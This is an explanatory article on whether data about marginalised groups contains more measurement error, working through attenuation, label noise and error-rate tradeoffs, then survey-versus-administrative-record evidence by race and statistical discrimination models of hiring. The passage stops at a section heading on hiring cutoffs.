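# Noisier data from marginalised groups: evidence for the claim and its consequences for fair prediction

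## What it means for one group's data to be noisier than another's

Banks, hospitals, courts and universities use statistical models to predict outcomes such as whether a borrower will repay or a patient will fall ill. Analysts fit these models to past records. Each record contains features, the facts the model uses to make a prediction, and a label, the recorded outcome it is trained to predict. Researchers who study the fairness of these models often start from the claim that records about disadvantaged groups contain more error than records about other people, and that the models therefore make more mistakes about those groups.

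The claim is common enough that theoretical papers use it as a mathematical assumption, without establishing it as a finding. In *When Should a Principal Delegate to an Agent in Selection Processes?* (2025), professors choose students using imperfect signals of quality, and the disadvantaged group "may be less well-understood", perhaps because of past marginalisation or because its members apply from small universities whose transcripts are hard to judge. The paper models this by giving that group's signal a higher variance. *LiLAW* (2025), which proposes a way to reweight training examples, supposes in a proof that underrepresented groups contain "a higher fraction of these harder cases". It attributes this to imbalance, label noise or distribution shift, which are quite different problems with different remedies.

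### Why people expect more error

The best-documented reason is that some people avoid institutions that keep records. Brayne (2014), in *Surveillance and System Avoidance*, used two large US surveys of young people to compare those who had been in contact with the police, courts or prisons with those who had not. With other characteristics held equal, 30% of people with such contact had gone without medical care they thought they needed, against 22% of the others, and 34% had no bank account, against 26%. The groups did not differ in this way in volunteering or religious participation, which involve little formal record-keeping. This suggests that people with such contact were avoiding record-keeping institutions rather than withdrawing from public life in general. Brayne also followed the same people over time, and those who came into contact with the criminal justice system between two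 survey waves had 48% higher odds of going without needed care.

Brayne calls this behaviour system avoidance and infers a fear of surveillance from the pattern. Later work has supported the link, but Remster and Kramer (2018), in *Race, space, and surveillance*, found that system avoidance is not specific to men of colour. It therefore seems to depend more on police contact than on race, and to affect racial groups unequally because police contact is unequal. Dwyer Emory and Sementilli (2025), in *Surveilling system exposure and parental institutional disengagement*, treat the link as well established and ask whether child support enforcement and child protective services have a similar effect on parents.

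This suggests that there are fewer records, but does not show that the existing ones are wrong. Lerman (2013), in *Big Data and Its Exclusions*, made an early version of this point about people whose information is "not regularly collected or analyzed", and Tucker (2023), in *Algorithmic Exclusion*, named the trouble algorithms have with sparse and missing data. Summaries computed from thin records are noisy. One late payment moves a credit score built on two accounts much more than a score built on twenty. Thin records can also distort a total without making any single entry less exact. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), which studies complaints to New York City's 311 line, warns that some people leave far fewer digital traces than others, so aggregate records misrepresent them.

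A further reason is that manufacturers designed and tested some instruments mostly on other people. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, lists pulse oximeters and AI for dermatology among the documented failures. The oximeter's error, though, is largely bias, which is systematic error that pushes measurements one way on average. Noise is random error, which scatters measurements around the truth.

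The same database can contain both random noise and systematic bias. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) reports interviews with policymakers who distrusted their own client records. Part of the problem was human error and the lack of standard practices across agencies, which would add random noise. The policymakers also suspected that some answers to a vulnerability questionnaire were "fluffed up", because case managers want housing for their clients and a higher score can lead to it. Inflated answers bias scores upward, and averaging over more clients would not remove that bias.

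### Noise in the features

Suppose that a clinic wants to predict some later health outcome from a patient's usual blood pressure. The clinic never observes the usual pressure, z. It has one reading, x, from one day:

x = z + u

Here u is the noise. In the classical model of measurement error, u averages zero and is independent of both z and the outcome. Because z and u are independent, their variances add. The share of the recorded variance that comes from the true quantity is the reliability:

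reliability = Var(z) / (Var(z) + Var(u))

Reliability is 1 for a perfect measurement and falls towards 0 as the noise grows. Economists more often use signal precision, which is the inverse of the noise variance, 1 / Var(u). Precision depends only on the noise, while reliability also depends on how much people truly differ. If a blood pressure cuff is equally noisy in two groups, it is less reliable in the group whose members have more similar pressures.

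Now let the outcome be y = α + βz, where β is the true slope. A least-squares regression of y on the reading x has the slope Cov(x, y) / Var(x). Since the noise is unrelated to y, the numerator is just Cov(z, y), which equals β × Var(z). The denominator is Var(z) + Var(u). So:

fitted slope = β × Var(z) / (Var(z) + Var(u)) = β × reliability

With a true slope of 1 and a true variance of 4, a noise variance of 1 gives a reliability of 0.8 and a fitted slope of 0.8. A noise variance of 4 lowers both to 0.5. The fitted slope shrinks as noise increases, which statisticians call attenuation. This happens because very high readings are partly high by chance, so the patients with those readings have less extreme true pressures and outcomes than the readings suggest.

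Predictions from the less reliable reading are also less accurate. The mean squared error is (1 − reliability) × β² × Var(z), which is 0.8 for the more reliable reading and 2 for the less reliable one. The predictions are also closer together. A patient whose reading is 10 points above average gets a prediction 8 points above average if the reading is the more reliable one, and 5 points above if it is the less reliable one. Each prediction is still the best linear forecast anyone can make from a reading of that quality. But the attenuated slope understates the effect of blood pressure, and it makes people with truly high values look closer to average than they are.

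Taking more readings per patient reduces the attenuation, but adding more patients does not, because the slope still converges to the attenuated value as the sample grows. Averaging four independent readings cuts the noise variance to a quarter, which in this example raises the reliability from 0.5 back to 0.8.

With several features, the pattern is more complicated, because noise in one feature can change the coefficients of others that correlate with it. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2020) gives the general formula. If group membership is among the features, a model will give it more weight as the other features get noisier.

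### Errors in the label

If the feature is exact and the noise is instead in a continuous label, the recorded outcome is y + e. When e averages zero at every value of the feature, Cov(x, y + e) equals Cov(x, y), so the slope does not change. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, prove that with many features, regression on the recorded outcome recovers the right coefficients in expectation if the error is uncorrelated with the features and with the true outcome. If the error does correlate with the features, the predictions are systematically wrong, and a group's predicted risks can be consistently too low.

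Even harmless label noise takes more data to average out, and it adds Var(e) to the squared error measured against the recorded labels. A model that predicts equally well for two groups will therefore look worse for the group with the noisier labels.

A yes/no label behaves differently. For a person with diabetes, the recorded label is either right or too low. For a person without diabetes, it is either right or too high. Among people with the same true status all the errors point the same way, so they cannot average to zero. Write m for the label's false negative rate, the share of true positives that the record shows as negative, and f for its false positive rate, the share of true negatives that it shows as positive. If both rates are the same for everyone, a flexible enough model with plenty of data learns this instead of the true probability:

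f + (1 − m − f) × true probability

If a record misses 30% of true cases (m = 0.3) and has no false positives (f = 0), a true risk of 10% becomes 7% and a true risk of 40% becomes 28%. The two kinds of error can cancel out in the total and still shrink the differences in risk between people. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have diabetes, and a record misses 18 of them and wrongly marks 18 of the 900 who don't have it. The recorded total is still 100, but m is 0.18 and f is 0.02, so every difference in risk between people shrinks to 80% of its true size.

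Label errors in real data seldom affect everyone equally. Mikhaeil and colleagues consider survey data in which the label is a diabetes diagnosis. They assume that nobody is wrongly diagnosed with diabetes and that uninsured people need more severe symptoms before a doctor diagnoses them. Under these assumptions, every error is a missed diagnosis, and missed diagnoses are more common among the uninsured. A model trained on these labels will underestimate uninsured people's risk. Researchers sometimes call such errors "label noise", but they bias the labels for the group as a whole.

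### Outcomes that are hard to predict, and groups that are small

Outcome noise is variation in the true outcome that the features cannot explain. Two patients with identical, perfectly recorded features can still have different outcomes. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) represents this noise in a linear model as a random term whose variance may differ between groups. The noise sets a minimum prediction error without biasing the slope of the fitted line. Correcting the existing records cannot lower that minimum, though adding an informative new feature could. With yes/no outcomes, the minimum depends on the risk. Even if every record is correct, the best guess is wrong 5% of the time for people who each have a 5% risk and half the time for people who each have a 50% risk.

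Sampling error comes from having few people, however good each person's record is. The variance of a group's average is the variance between individuals divided by the number of individuals. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) uses this textbook formula to argue for caution about sparse groups. If individuals vary with a standard deviation of 10, the average of 2,500 people has a standard error of 0.2 and the average of 25 people has one of 2. Fitted coefficients also vary more when they are estimated from few people, as do the accuracy figures an auditor computes, so a small group's results can look very bad or very good by chance.

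More data reduces sampling error, and how much more is needed depends on outcome noise. In the model of Fallah and colleagues, if the groups count equally and their features are distributed alike, the best way to split a fixed sampling budget is in proportion to the standard deviation of each group's outcome noise. A group with twice the standard deviation should supply twice as many people. Counterintuitively, they also find that when both groups share one model and the covariances of the features are known, the extra error from a small sample is not concentrated in the smaller group, because both groups use the same imprecise coefficients. The extra error is larger for the group whose features vary more.

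*Position* (2024), a paper on models and marginalised communities, lists small samples separately from distributions that differ from the majority's. This separation seems right to methodologists because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of a group's own pattern but does not make that pattern the same as everyone else's.

### Reading the error rates

Different measures of accuracy can give conflicting results. The table below shows made-up counts for two groups of 1,000 people. The model gives each person a score of 80% or 5%, and those who score 80% count as predicted positives.

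| | Score 80% (predicted positive) | Score 5% (predicted negative) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, truly positive | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Group A, truly negative | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Group B, truly positive | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Group B, truly negative | 20 | 855 | 875 |

A model's false negative rate is the share of actual positives that it predicts to be negative. In group A this is 40 out of 200, or 20%. Its false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that it predicts to be positive, here 40 out of 800, or 5%. A model is calibrated if, among people with the same score, the share who are actually positive matches that score. Of the 200 people in group A with a score of 80%, 160 (80%) are actually positive, and of the 800 with a score of 5%, 40 (5%) are, so the model is perfectly calibrated for this group.

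The model is also perfectly calibrated in group B, where 80 of the 100 people with high scores have the outcome, as do 45 of the 900 with low scores. Group B's false negative rate is 45 out of 125, or 36%, and its false positive rate is about 2%. Overall, 6.5% of its predictions are wrong, compared with 8% in group A. The scores mean the same thing in both groups, and no record contains an error. The error rates differ because group B has fewer people with high scores. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026), a study of mortality prediction from hospital records, restates the general result that when an outcome is more common in one group, a model cannot generally have both calibration and equal error rates. A higher false negative rate is therefore weak evidence about the quality of a group's data.

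### Why lower accuracy does not show noisier data

*One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) attributes performance gaps between patient groups to medical datasets that are "noisy, incomplete, and imbalanced". That may well be true, but a gap alone does not show how much each of those problems contributes, or whether any of them does.

Khani and Liang give a counterexample in which equally noisy data still produce larger errors for one group. They add the same amount of noise to everybody's features and assume unlimited data, so neither group has worse information than the other. The true feature averages 1 in one group and 4 in the other, the lower group is twice as large, and the noise variance is 1 in both. They fit a single model that does not use group membership as a feature. The true feature accounts for only 8/11 of the variance in the pooled noisy feature, so the fitted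 line is too flat and pulls predictions toward the pooled average. That average is 2, which is further from the higher group's mean than from the lower group's. The model therefore predicts outcomes that are 0.55 too low on average for the higher group and 0.27 too high for the lower one. The mean squared errors are about 0.90 and 0.64 respectively, a difference of some 40%. In real data on school grades and on crime rates, adding noise widened the gap between groups in the same way. It had no such effect in data on law students, where the groups already had similar distributions.

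*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) calls it a "common belief" that unfairness mainly stems from biased or noisy data, and proves that unequal error can arise without either. Some tasks are inherently more uncertain for one group. Finite samples can produce disparities even when a perfect rule exists and every record is correct, and a model may be too simple to represent a pattern that holds only in one group. The proofs do not establish how often each cause occurs in practice, but they do show that a gap in error between groups is not enough by itself to identify the cause.

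Further analysis of the same data often cannot settle the matter either. In the blood pressure example with a true slope of 1 and a reliability of 0.5, the readings have a variance of 8, the fitted slope is 0.5, and the leftover variance around the line is 2. If every quantity has a bell-shaped distribution, a group with perfect readings of variance 8, a true slope of 0.5 and outcome noise of variance 2 would produce exactly the same data. The clinic should take more readings in the first group, but doing so in the second would waste money because the readings there are already perfect.

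Label errors can even make a model look better for the group with the worse records. In the table, the model misses 40 of group A's 200 positives, a false negative rate of 20%. If doctors rarely test people whom the model did not flag, and half of those 40 therefore never enter the record, an auditor would count 20 false negatives among 180 recorded positives and report a rate of 11%. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) examines this problem in data on COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants, where some people reoffend without the data showing it. It concludes that, without explicit limits on how many reoffenders are hidden, we cannot know even whether white or Black defendants have the higher false negative rate.

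Fairness corrections can also fail when label errors differ by group. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, showed that forcing a model to satisfy a parity rule while ignoring those differences can reduce both its accuracy and its fairness. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that, in a lending example with a biased label, every constraint that depends on that label fails in a similar way.

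Validation data would settle the matter, meaning a sample in which researchers can compare the error-prone measurement with a trusted one, person by person and within each group. The comparison gives the size of the noise and of any bias, along with the label's false negative and false positive rates. *KAISEN* cites a case in which a hospital algorithm used the cost of care as its label for health need and gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients. Discovering this disparity required a measure of illness separate from cost.

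Repeated measurements are a cheaper but partial substitute for a trusted measurement. If two readings have independent noise of the same size, the correlation between them equals the reliability, but it doesn't reveal a bias that both readings share. Where there is no trusted measurement, Mikhaeil and colleagues recommend using outside knowledge, such as public health estimates of undiagnosed diabetes, and checking how much the predictions change under different assumptions about the error. Household surveys are one of the few cases where researchers can do better, because they can match people's answers to government records and compute error rates separately by race.

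## Household surveys checked against government records

US government surveys ask households whether they received food assistance, unemployment insurance, Social Security or other benefits. Agencies also keep their own records of whom they paid. Meyer, Mittag and Wu (2024), in *Race, Ethnicity, and Measurement Error*, reviewed eighteen studies that compare survey answers with agency records person by person, and collected the error rates for each racial and ethnic group. Few of the original studies had discussed differences between groups. For most benefits, the surveys miss a larger share of Black and Hispanic recipients than of white ones, sometimes much larger.

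### How the linking works

Nearly all the studies use three Census Bureau surveys. The Current Population Survey (CPS) is the source of official US income and poverty statistics. The American Community Survey (ACS) is the country's largest household survey. The Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP) interviews the same households every four months and has the best survey data on benefits.

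Surveys and benefit records don't share an identifier, so the Census Bureau has to create one. It takes each respondent's name, address, sex and date of birth and looks for the same person in a reference file of Social Security numbers. If it finds a match, it attaches a scrambled version of the number to the survey response. It does the same for the benefit records, and researchers use the scrambled numbers to join the two. In recent years the Bureau has matched over 90% of survey respondents and nearly everyone in the benefit records.

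The reference file also helps researchers interpret a missing benefit record. A respondent who has a scrambled number but no benefit record probably received no benefits. Researchers can't check respondents without a number, so almost all the studies drop them, and many reweight the rest to resemble the full population.

Meyer and colleagues treat the benefit records as close to the truth because agencies verify applicants' details and because most of the records show actual payments, so people who have left a programme don't count as recipients. But states run food assistance and cash welfare, so studies of those programmes cover only the states that shared their files. Race and ethnicity come from the survey answers, which nobody has checked.

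Some matches must be wrong, and little is known about how many. Random mismatches would make the groups look more alike than they are. If the Bureau links a true recipient to a stranger who received nothing, a correct report of the benefit looks like a false positive, and a failure to report it looks correct. Meyer, Mittag and Goerge concluded in earlier work that linkage errors tend to inflate the measured rate of false positives and lower that of false negatives. If mismatches are more common among minorities, the true difference in false negatives is probably larger than the studies show, but some of the difference in false positives could be due to the mismatches.

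### How often the surveys are wrong

Here a false negative is a recipient whom the survey records as a non-recipient, and a false positive is a non-recipient whom it records as a recipient. The table gives the rates that Meyer and colleagues collected for white, Black and Hispanic people.

| Benefit and survey | False negatives: white | Black | Hispanic | False positives: white | Black | Hispanic |
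|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security, 2013 CPS | 6.4% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 42.9% | 45.6% | 39.6% |
| Unemployment insurance, 2011 CPS | 33.2% | 49.0% | 51.5% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Unemployment insurance, 2010 SIPP | 33.3% | 50.0% | 42.2% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Food assistance, 2010–13 SIPP | 15.9% | 19.5% | 20.0% | 1.5% | 8.0% | 4.9% |
| Food assistance, 2014–20 SIPP | 24.5% | 25.1% | – | 0.4% | 1.5% | – |
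| Medicaid, 2002 CPS | 42.8% | 42.9% | 43.7% | 2.3% | 5.6% | 4.5% |
| Medicare, 2014 CPS | 3.8% | 5.4% | 5.3% | 54.5% | 55.9% | 41.4% |
| Private pensions, 2013 CPS | 45.5% | 46.8% | 56.2% | 10.1% | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Private pensions, 2013 ACS | 43.7% | 40.0% | 49.7% | 9.1% | 11.7% | 7.4% |

The largest differences are in unemployment insurance. In the CPS, the false negative rate is about 16 percentage points higher for Black recipients than for white recipients, and about 18 points higher for Hispanic recipients. For Social Security, the differences are smaller in points, but the survey is more than twice as likely to miss a Black or Hispanic recipient as a white one. The only exception is private pensions in the ACS, where the survey missed a smaller share of Black recipients than of white recipients. The differences for Medicaid are tiny, as is the Black–white difference for food assistance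 in the later SIPP data, so the size of the problem depends a lot on the benefit and the survey.

False positive rates are higher for Black people than for white people in every row, but for Hispanic people they are higher in only half of the comparisons. The high rates for Social Security and Medicare apply to few people, because those samples contain only people aged 65 or over, nearly all of whom receive these benefits. About 12% of the white people in the Social Security sample received no Social Security, and the survey wrongly recorded a benefit for 43% of them, or 5% of all white people in the sample.

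The wrong denominator can also make false negatives look rarer. A March 2024 draft by Meyer and colleagues reported false negative rates for Social Security of 11.5% for Black people, 11.2% for Hispanic people and 5.6% for white people. Those numbers are shares of everyone aged 65 or over, including people who received no Social Security. The revised review divides by the number of true recipients, which gives the higher rates in the table.

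The raw rates have no significance tests, and some are based on few people. The 20.0% for Hispanic recipients of food assistance, for example, is 64 missed recipients out of 320. Several of the studies provide a better test by regressing misreporting on race and ethnicity while controlling for characteristics such as age, education, family type and income. In these regressions, the Black–white difference in false negatives mostly stayed between 7 and 11 percentage points for food assistance, cash welfare and unemployment insurance. For unemployment insurance in the CPS, the controls reduced the Black–white difference from about 16 points to 9 and the Hispanic–white difference from about 18 points to 12, so they explain some of the difference but not most of it.

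The adjusted racial differences in false positive rates are usually below 2 percentage points, but this is large compared with the low rates for white people. Race is also a strong predictor of errors compared with other characteristics. In data from New York, the Black–white difference in false negative rates was up to nearly four times the difference between households at the poverty line and those with twice that income.

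### What the errors do to measured gaps

A group's recorded rate of receipt has two parts: the true recipients whom the survey catches and the non-recipients whom it wrongly counts. With m again for the false negative rate and f for the false positive rate:

recorded rate = true rate × (1 − m) + (1 − true rate) × f

Suppose 10% of white people and 13% of Black people receive a benefit. A survey misses 33% of the white recipients and 49% of the Black recipients, and has no false positives. The recorded rates are then 10% × 0.67 = 6.7% and 13% × 0.51 = 6.6%. The true difference of 3 percentage points disappears from the data, and a larger sample would not correct the error.

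Something close to this happens with unemployment insurance in the CPS. According to tax records, 5.9% of white adults, 8.3% of Black adults and 6.2% of Hispanic adults received it, but the survey recorded 4.2%, 4.8% and 3.4%. The Black–white difference shrinks from 2.4 points to 0.6, and Hispanic adults appear less likely than white adults to receive it when they are slightly more likely. Putting the published error rates into the formula gives 4.2%, 5.0% and 3.7%, close to what the survey recorded.

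Part of this shrinkage would happen even if the survey were equally inaccurate for everyone. As with yes/no labels, equal error rates shrink every difference to 1 − m − f of its true size. If Black adults had the same error rates as white adults, the survey would record their 2.4-point difference as 1.6 points. The extra errors in Black adults' data account for the remaining drop from 1.6 to 0.6 points.

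The errors can also exaggerate a gap. In the Social Security sample, the linked records imply that about 88% of white people and 84% of Black people aged 65 or over receive benefits. The survey also records about 88% for white people, because its false positives almost cancel its false negatives, but it records only 80% for Black people, for whom the errors don't cancel. The gap therefore appears to be almost 8 points instead of about 4. In both programmes, the survey understates the share of Black people receiving benefits relative to the share of white people, which hides a gap when Black people are more likely to receive benefits and widens it when they are less likely to.

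The pattern holds after adjusting for other characteristics. In New York, Black households are 2.9 percentage points more likely to receive food assistance than otherwise similar white households in the CPS, but 10.8 points more likely in the agency records. For unemployment insurance, the adjusted Black–white difference is a statistically insignificant 0.6 points in the CPS and 2.8 points in the records.

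The pattern is weaker for dollar amounts. Among people recorded as receiving unemployment insurance in both sources, the CPS understates average payments by about 8% for white people, 13% for Black people and 14% for Hispanic people. It overstates cash welfare payments for all three groups. These comparisons are weak evidence about recipients in general, because they leave out everyone the survey missed and the people who remain may be unusually accurate reporters.

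When surveys miss benefits, people look poorer than they are. The most comprehensive correction, by Meyer and Wu, used records for earnings, pensions, taxes, food assistance, housing assistance and several other sources of income. It lowered the 2016 poverty rate from 14.7% to 7.5% for Black people, from 13.6% to 8.0% for Hispanic people and from 6.4% to 3.9% for white people. The Black–white gap fell from 8.3 percentage points to 3.6, and the Hispanic–white gap from 7.2 to 4.1.

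Other corrections change the gaps much less. Two studies of people aged 65 or over found that the Black–white poverty gap narrowed, but the Hispanic–white gap stayed the same in one and grew by half a point in the other. One study that corrected only food assistance found almost no change in the Black–white gap. Adding a missing benefit changes the poverty rate only if it lifts someone over the poverty line. The change in the gap therefore depends on how many people in each group have incomes just below the line and how much income the survey missed for them, not on error rates alone.

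### Correcting the estimates

For simple rates of receipt, published error rates are enough for a correction. Rearranging the formula gives:

true rate = (recorded rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

The table below applies this to unemployment insurance in the CPS, first using CPS error rates and then SIPP error rates.

| Rate of unemployment insurance receipt | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
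| Tax records | 5.9% | 8.3% | 6.2% |
| Recorded in the CPS | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| Corrected with CPS error rates | 5.9% | 8.0% | 5.6% |
| Corrected with SIPP error rates | 5.0% | 6.6% | 3.7% |

With error rates from the same survey, the correction recovers most of the Black–white difference. It is less successful for Hispanic adults, partly because the published rates are rounded, and a tenth of a percentage point in the false positive rate matters when only a few per cent of people receive a benefit. The correction works much worse with error rates from SIPP and barely changes the Hispanic figure, even though both surveys ask about the same benefit in nearly the same year. Using error rates from another survey is therefore risky. Meyer and colleagues are more optimistic about using rates from earlier years or other states, which previous studies found can work reasonably well.

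Corrections also need a separate error rate for each group. Comparing a survey's total with the agency's may show, for example, that the survey misses a third of all recipients, but not how many it misses in each group. Scaling every group up by the same factor corrects the total but leaves the ratio between groups unchanged. Meyer and colleagues make the same point about corrections that rely only on survey data and totals.

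Regressions need a different correction, because the error may vary with income, age and the other variables in the model. If m and f are constant, a researcher can fit the regression to the recorded answers while allowing for the known chance that each one is wrong. Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton published an estimator of this kind in 1998, and later work found that it performs well with error rates from linked data. If the error rates vary between people, the researcher needs a model that predicts each person's chance of misreporting, and this model must include race and ethnicity to compare racial and ethnic groups. Meyer and colleagues want statistical agencies to publish such models regularly, since outside researchers often can't use the linked data. For researchers with access, the simplest remedy is to replace the survey answers with the payment records.

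### Why the errors might differ

No one has established why the surveys are less accurate for minorities. People may be embarrassed to say that they receive benefits, perhaps more so in some groups, but Meyer and colleagues doubt that this stigma plays a large role. Stigma should produce more false negatives, where people don't report benefits they receive, and fewer false positives, where they report benefits they don't receive. Minorities tend to have more of both. People also fail to report pensions and unemployment insurance at least as often as food assistance, which probably carries more stigma.

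This argument is persuasive for Black respondents but weaker for Hispanic ones. After adjustment, Hispanic people in New York have more false negatives for cash welfare than white people and slightly fewer false positives. Stigma would produce this pattern, and one would expect cash welfare to carry stigma. Wrong matches might explain some of the extra false positives in any group. Stigma could also coexist with another problem that produces errors in both directions, such as confusion about which programme a payment came from.

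Mistrust of government is another possible explanation. It would fit the system avoidance that Brayne found among people who had been in contact with the police, courts or prisons. But if mistrust mainly leads people to conceal benefits, it also fails to explain the false positives. To explain those, it would also have to make people answer carelessly, which is plausible but untested here.

Interviewer error is the most practical explanation to investigate. Error rates vary substantially between interviewers, and minorities may more often get the less accurate ones. Interviews may also go worse when the interviewer and respondent have different backgrounds. Survey managers could address both problems through training and by changing who interviews whom, and survey answers linked to government records would let them check whether these changes reduce errors.

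Some of the errors may not come from respondents. When someone skips a question, the Census Bureau fills in an answer, and several of the studies count wrong fill-ins as survey errors. The study of food assistance in 2014–20 excluded filled-in answers and found a Black–white difference in false negatives of about half a point. The earlier SIPP study included them and found a difference of 3.6 points. The two studies cover different years and states, so this comparison is only suggestive. Fill-ins can't explain all the differences, because the regressions for unemployment insurance control for them and still show large differences.

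### Older studies of status and earnings

Sociologists compared response errors by race decades before anyone linked these surveys to benefit records. *Response Errors of Black and Nonblack Males in Models of Status Inheritance* (Bielby, Hauser and Featherman 1976; journal article 1977) used a 1973 survey that asked men about their fathers' jobs and education, their parents' income, and their own schooling and jobs. About three weeks after the men returned a questionnaire, interviewers phoned 578 nonblack men and 348 Black men and asked many of the same questions again. An earlier household interview provided another report of schooling and current job. The researchers had no official records to check the answers against, so they used these repeated reports to estimate how much of the variation in the answers came from real differences between men and how much came from error.

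A model with purely random errors fitted the data well for nonblack men but not for Black men, whose errors in different answers seemed to be related. For example, Black men's questionnaire answers appeared to overstate how similar their first jobs were to their fathers' jobs. This result is fragile because even the researchers' best model for Black men fitted poorly, and the random-error model fitted well when they kept only the Black men who had answered every question.

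The questionnaire's measure of father's occupational status had a reliability of 0.85 among nonblack men and only 0.45 among Black men, mainly because Black men's fathers had much more similar jobs. The standard deviation of fathers' true status was 9.0 points on the status scale for Black men and 22.4 for nonblack men. The standard deviation of the noise was almost the same in both groups, at 10.0 points for Black men and 9.4 for nonblack men. If Black men's answers had been exactly as noisy as nonblack men's, their reliability would still have been only 0.48.

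Schooling is a better example of noisier data. In the household interview, the noise had a standard deviation of 1.0 years for nonblack men and 1.5 years for Black men, although the true variation in schooling was similar in both groups. But the comparison depended on how the researchers collected the answers, since nonblack men's answers were noisier in the mailed questionnaire.

Noise in a feature flattens the fitted slope, and in this data it flattened the slope more for Black men. Before correction for the errors, an extra year of schooling was associated with 4.8 more points of first-job status for nonblack men and 2.5 more for Black men. After correction, the figures were 5.6 and 3.7. The slope for Black men rose from 52% to 66% of the slope for nonblack men, so ignoring the errors had exaggerated a real difference between the groups.

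Earnings have a different kind of error. *Do Survey Data Estimate Earnings Inequality Correctly?* (Kim and Tamborini, 2012) examined measurement errors among Black and white male workers. Their later paper, *Response Error in Earnings* (2014), compared SIPP answers with the W-2 forms on which employers report wages. It found that the errors were mean-reverting, with low earners tending to report too much and high earners too little. Classical noise would leave group averages unchanged, but mean-reverting errors can shrink the gaps between them. Suppose the overall average is $50,000 and everyone's answer moves a tenth of the way towards it. A group that averages $30,000 will report an average of $32,000, and a group that averages $60,000 will report $59,000, so the gap shrinks from $30,000 to $27,000.

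*Examining the Black-White Earnings Differential with Administrative Records* (Giedon, Heggeness and colleagues, 2017) compared answers to the Current Population Survey with Social Security earnings records and found that survey data understate the earnings gap between Black and white men. Meyer and colleagues left earnings out of their review because they don't think any record gives the true amount. An employer's form, for instance, doesn't include unreported cash work.

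Survey errors differ by race in these studies, but their effect on measured inequality depends on the type of error. Surveys miss benefits, and correcting for this usually narrows the Black–white poverty gap. They also measure schooling with noise, and correcting for that brings the two groups' estimated returns to schooling closer together. But surveys understate the spread of earnings, so replacing survey earnings with official records widens the earnings gap. A researcher who knows only that one group's answers are less accurate therefore can't tell whether the survey makes that group look better or worse off than it is.

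## Hiring on a less precise signal

Researchers can check survey answers against payment records, but no record shows a job applicant's true ability. Economists have therefore studied noisy information in hiring mostly through theory. Their basic model, from the 1970s, describes an employer who has no prejudice but whose test, interview or reading of a CV gives less precise information about one group than about another.

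Phelps (1972) introduced the model in a three-page article, *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*. In the main cases, the test is equally noisy for everyone, but the employer believes that Black applicants are less qualified on average and, in one version, that their abilities also vary more. Phelps considers a noisier test for Black applicants only briefly, at the end. Aigner and Cain (1977) gave the noisier test a much larger role in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*. They assumed that both groups have the same average ability, because discrimination means unequal pay for equal ability. They also assumed that tests are less reliable for Black workers, citing research on college admissions tests.

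### The employer's estimate

An applicant's score is their true ability plus noise. If ability and noise both have bell-shaped distributions, the best estimate of ability is a straight line in the score, and its slope is the test's reliability. The line passes through the group's average, so:

estimated ability = group mean + reliability × (score − group mean)

Rearranging gives:

estimated ability = reliability × score + (1 − reliability) × group mean

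The employer uses only the score if the test is perfect, and gives everyone in the group the same estimate, the group mean, if the test is worthless. Between these extremes, the employer moves each estimate from the score towards the group mean, and moves it further when the test is noisier. Statisticians call this shrinkage.

Suppose ability has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in two groups. Group A's test has a noise variance of 0.25 and therefore a reliability of 0.8. Group B's test has a noise variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.5. An applicant who scores 2 has an estimated ability of 1.6 in group A and 1.0 in group B. For an applicant who scores −2, the estimates are −1.6 and −1.0. These estimates are accurate on average, since people in group B who score 2 have an average ability of 1.

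The employer's estimates are not accurate on average for people of a given ability. Applicants with a true ability of 2 also score 2 on average, because the noise averages zero. The employer therefore undervalues them by 0.4 on average in group A and by 1.0 in group B. It overvalues applicants with an ability of −2 by the same amounts. Noise in the test harms the strongest members of group B and helps the weakest.

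### Why average pay stays equal

Aigner and Cain objected that a less precise signal for one group doesn't produce a gap in average pay between the groups. Suppose the employer hires everyone and pays each worker their estimated ability. The average score in a group equals its average ability, so the average estimate is reliability × mean + (1 − reliability) × mean, which equals the mean. Strong workers in group B lose exactly as much in total as weak workers gain. Individuals of equal ability still get unequal pay, but Aigner and Cain pointed out that this happens within every group whenever information is imperfect.

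The model also only partly fits the wage data. Aigner and Cain cited studies in which Black workers' pay fell further behind white workers' pay as schooling or experience rose. A less reliable signal would produce this pattern, but it would also mean that Black workers with low scores earn more than white workers with the same scores. Aigner and Cain knew of no data that showed this.

A pay gap can arise if employers dislike uncertainty. After seeing the score, the employer faces a remaining variance in ability of (1 − reliability) × Var(ability), which is 0.2 in group A and 0.5 in group B. An employer who deducts an amount proportional to this variance will pay group B less on average. Aigner and Cain doubted that such deductions could explain real pay gaps, which they put at perhaps 10 to 30% for workers with the same schooling. Large firms can spread the risk over many workers, and less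 cautious employers would bid up the wages of underpaid workers. A large deduction would also make it profitable to develop a better test.

A noisier signal can also lower a group's average pay when workers choose how much to invest in their own skills. In the example, an extra unit of ability raises expected pay by 0.8 in group A but only by 0.5 in group B, so people in group B have less reason to pay for training. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau, 2022) describes an earlier model by Lundberg and Startz in which workers in the noisier group invest less and earn less on average. If employers can't use group membership to set wages, both groups face the same reward for ability and invest equally.

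### Hiring above a cutoff

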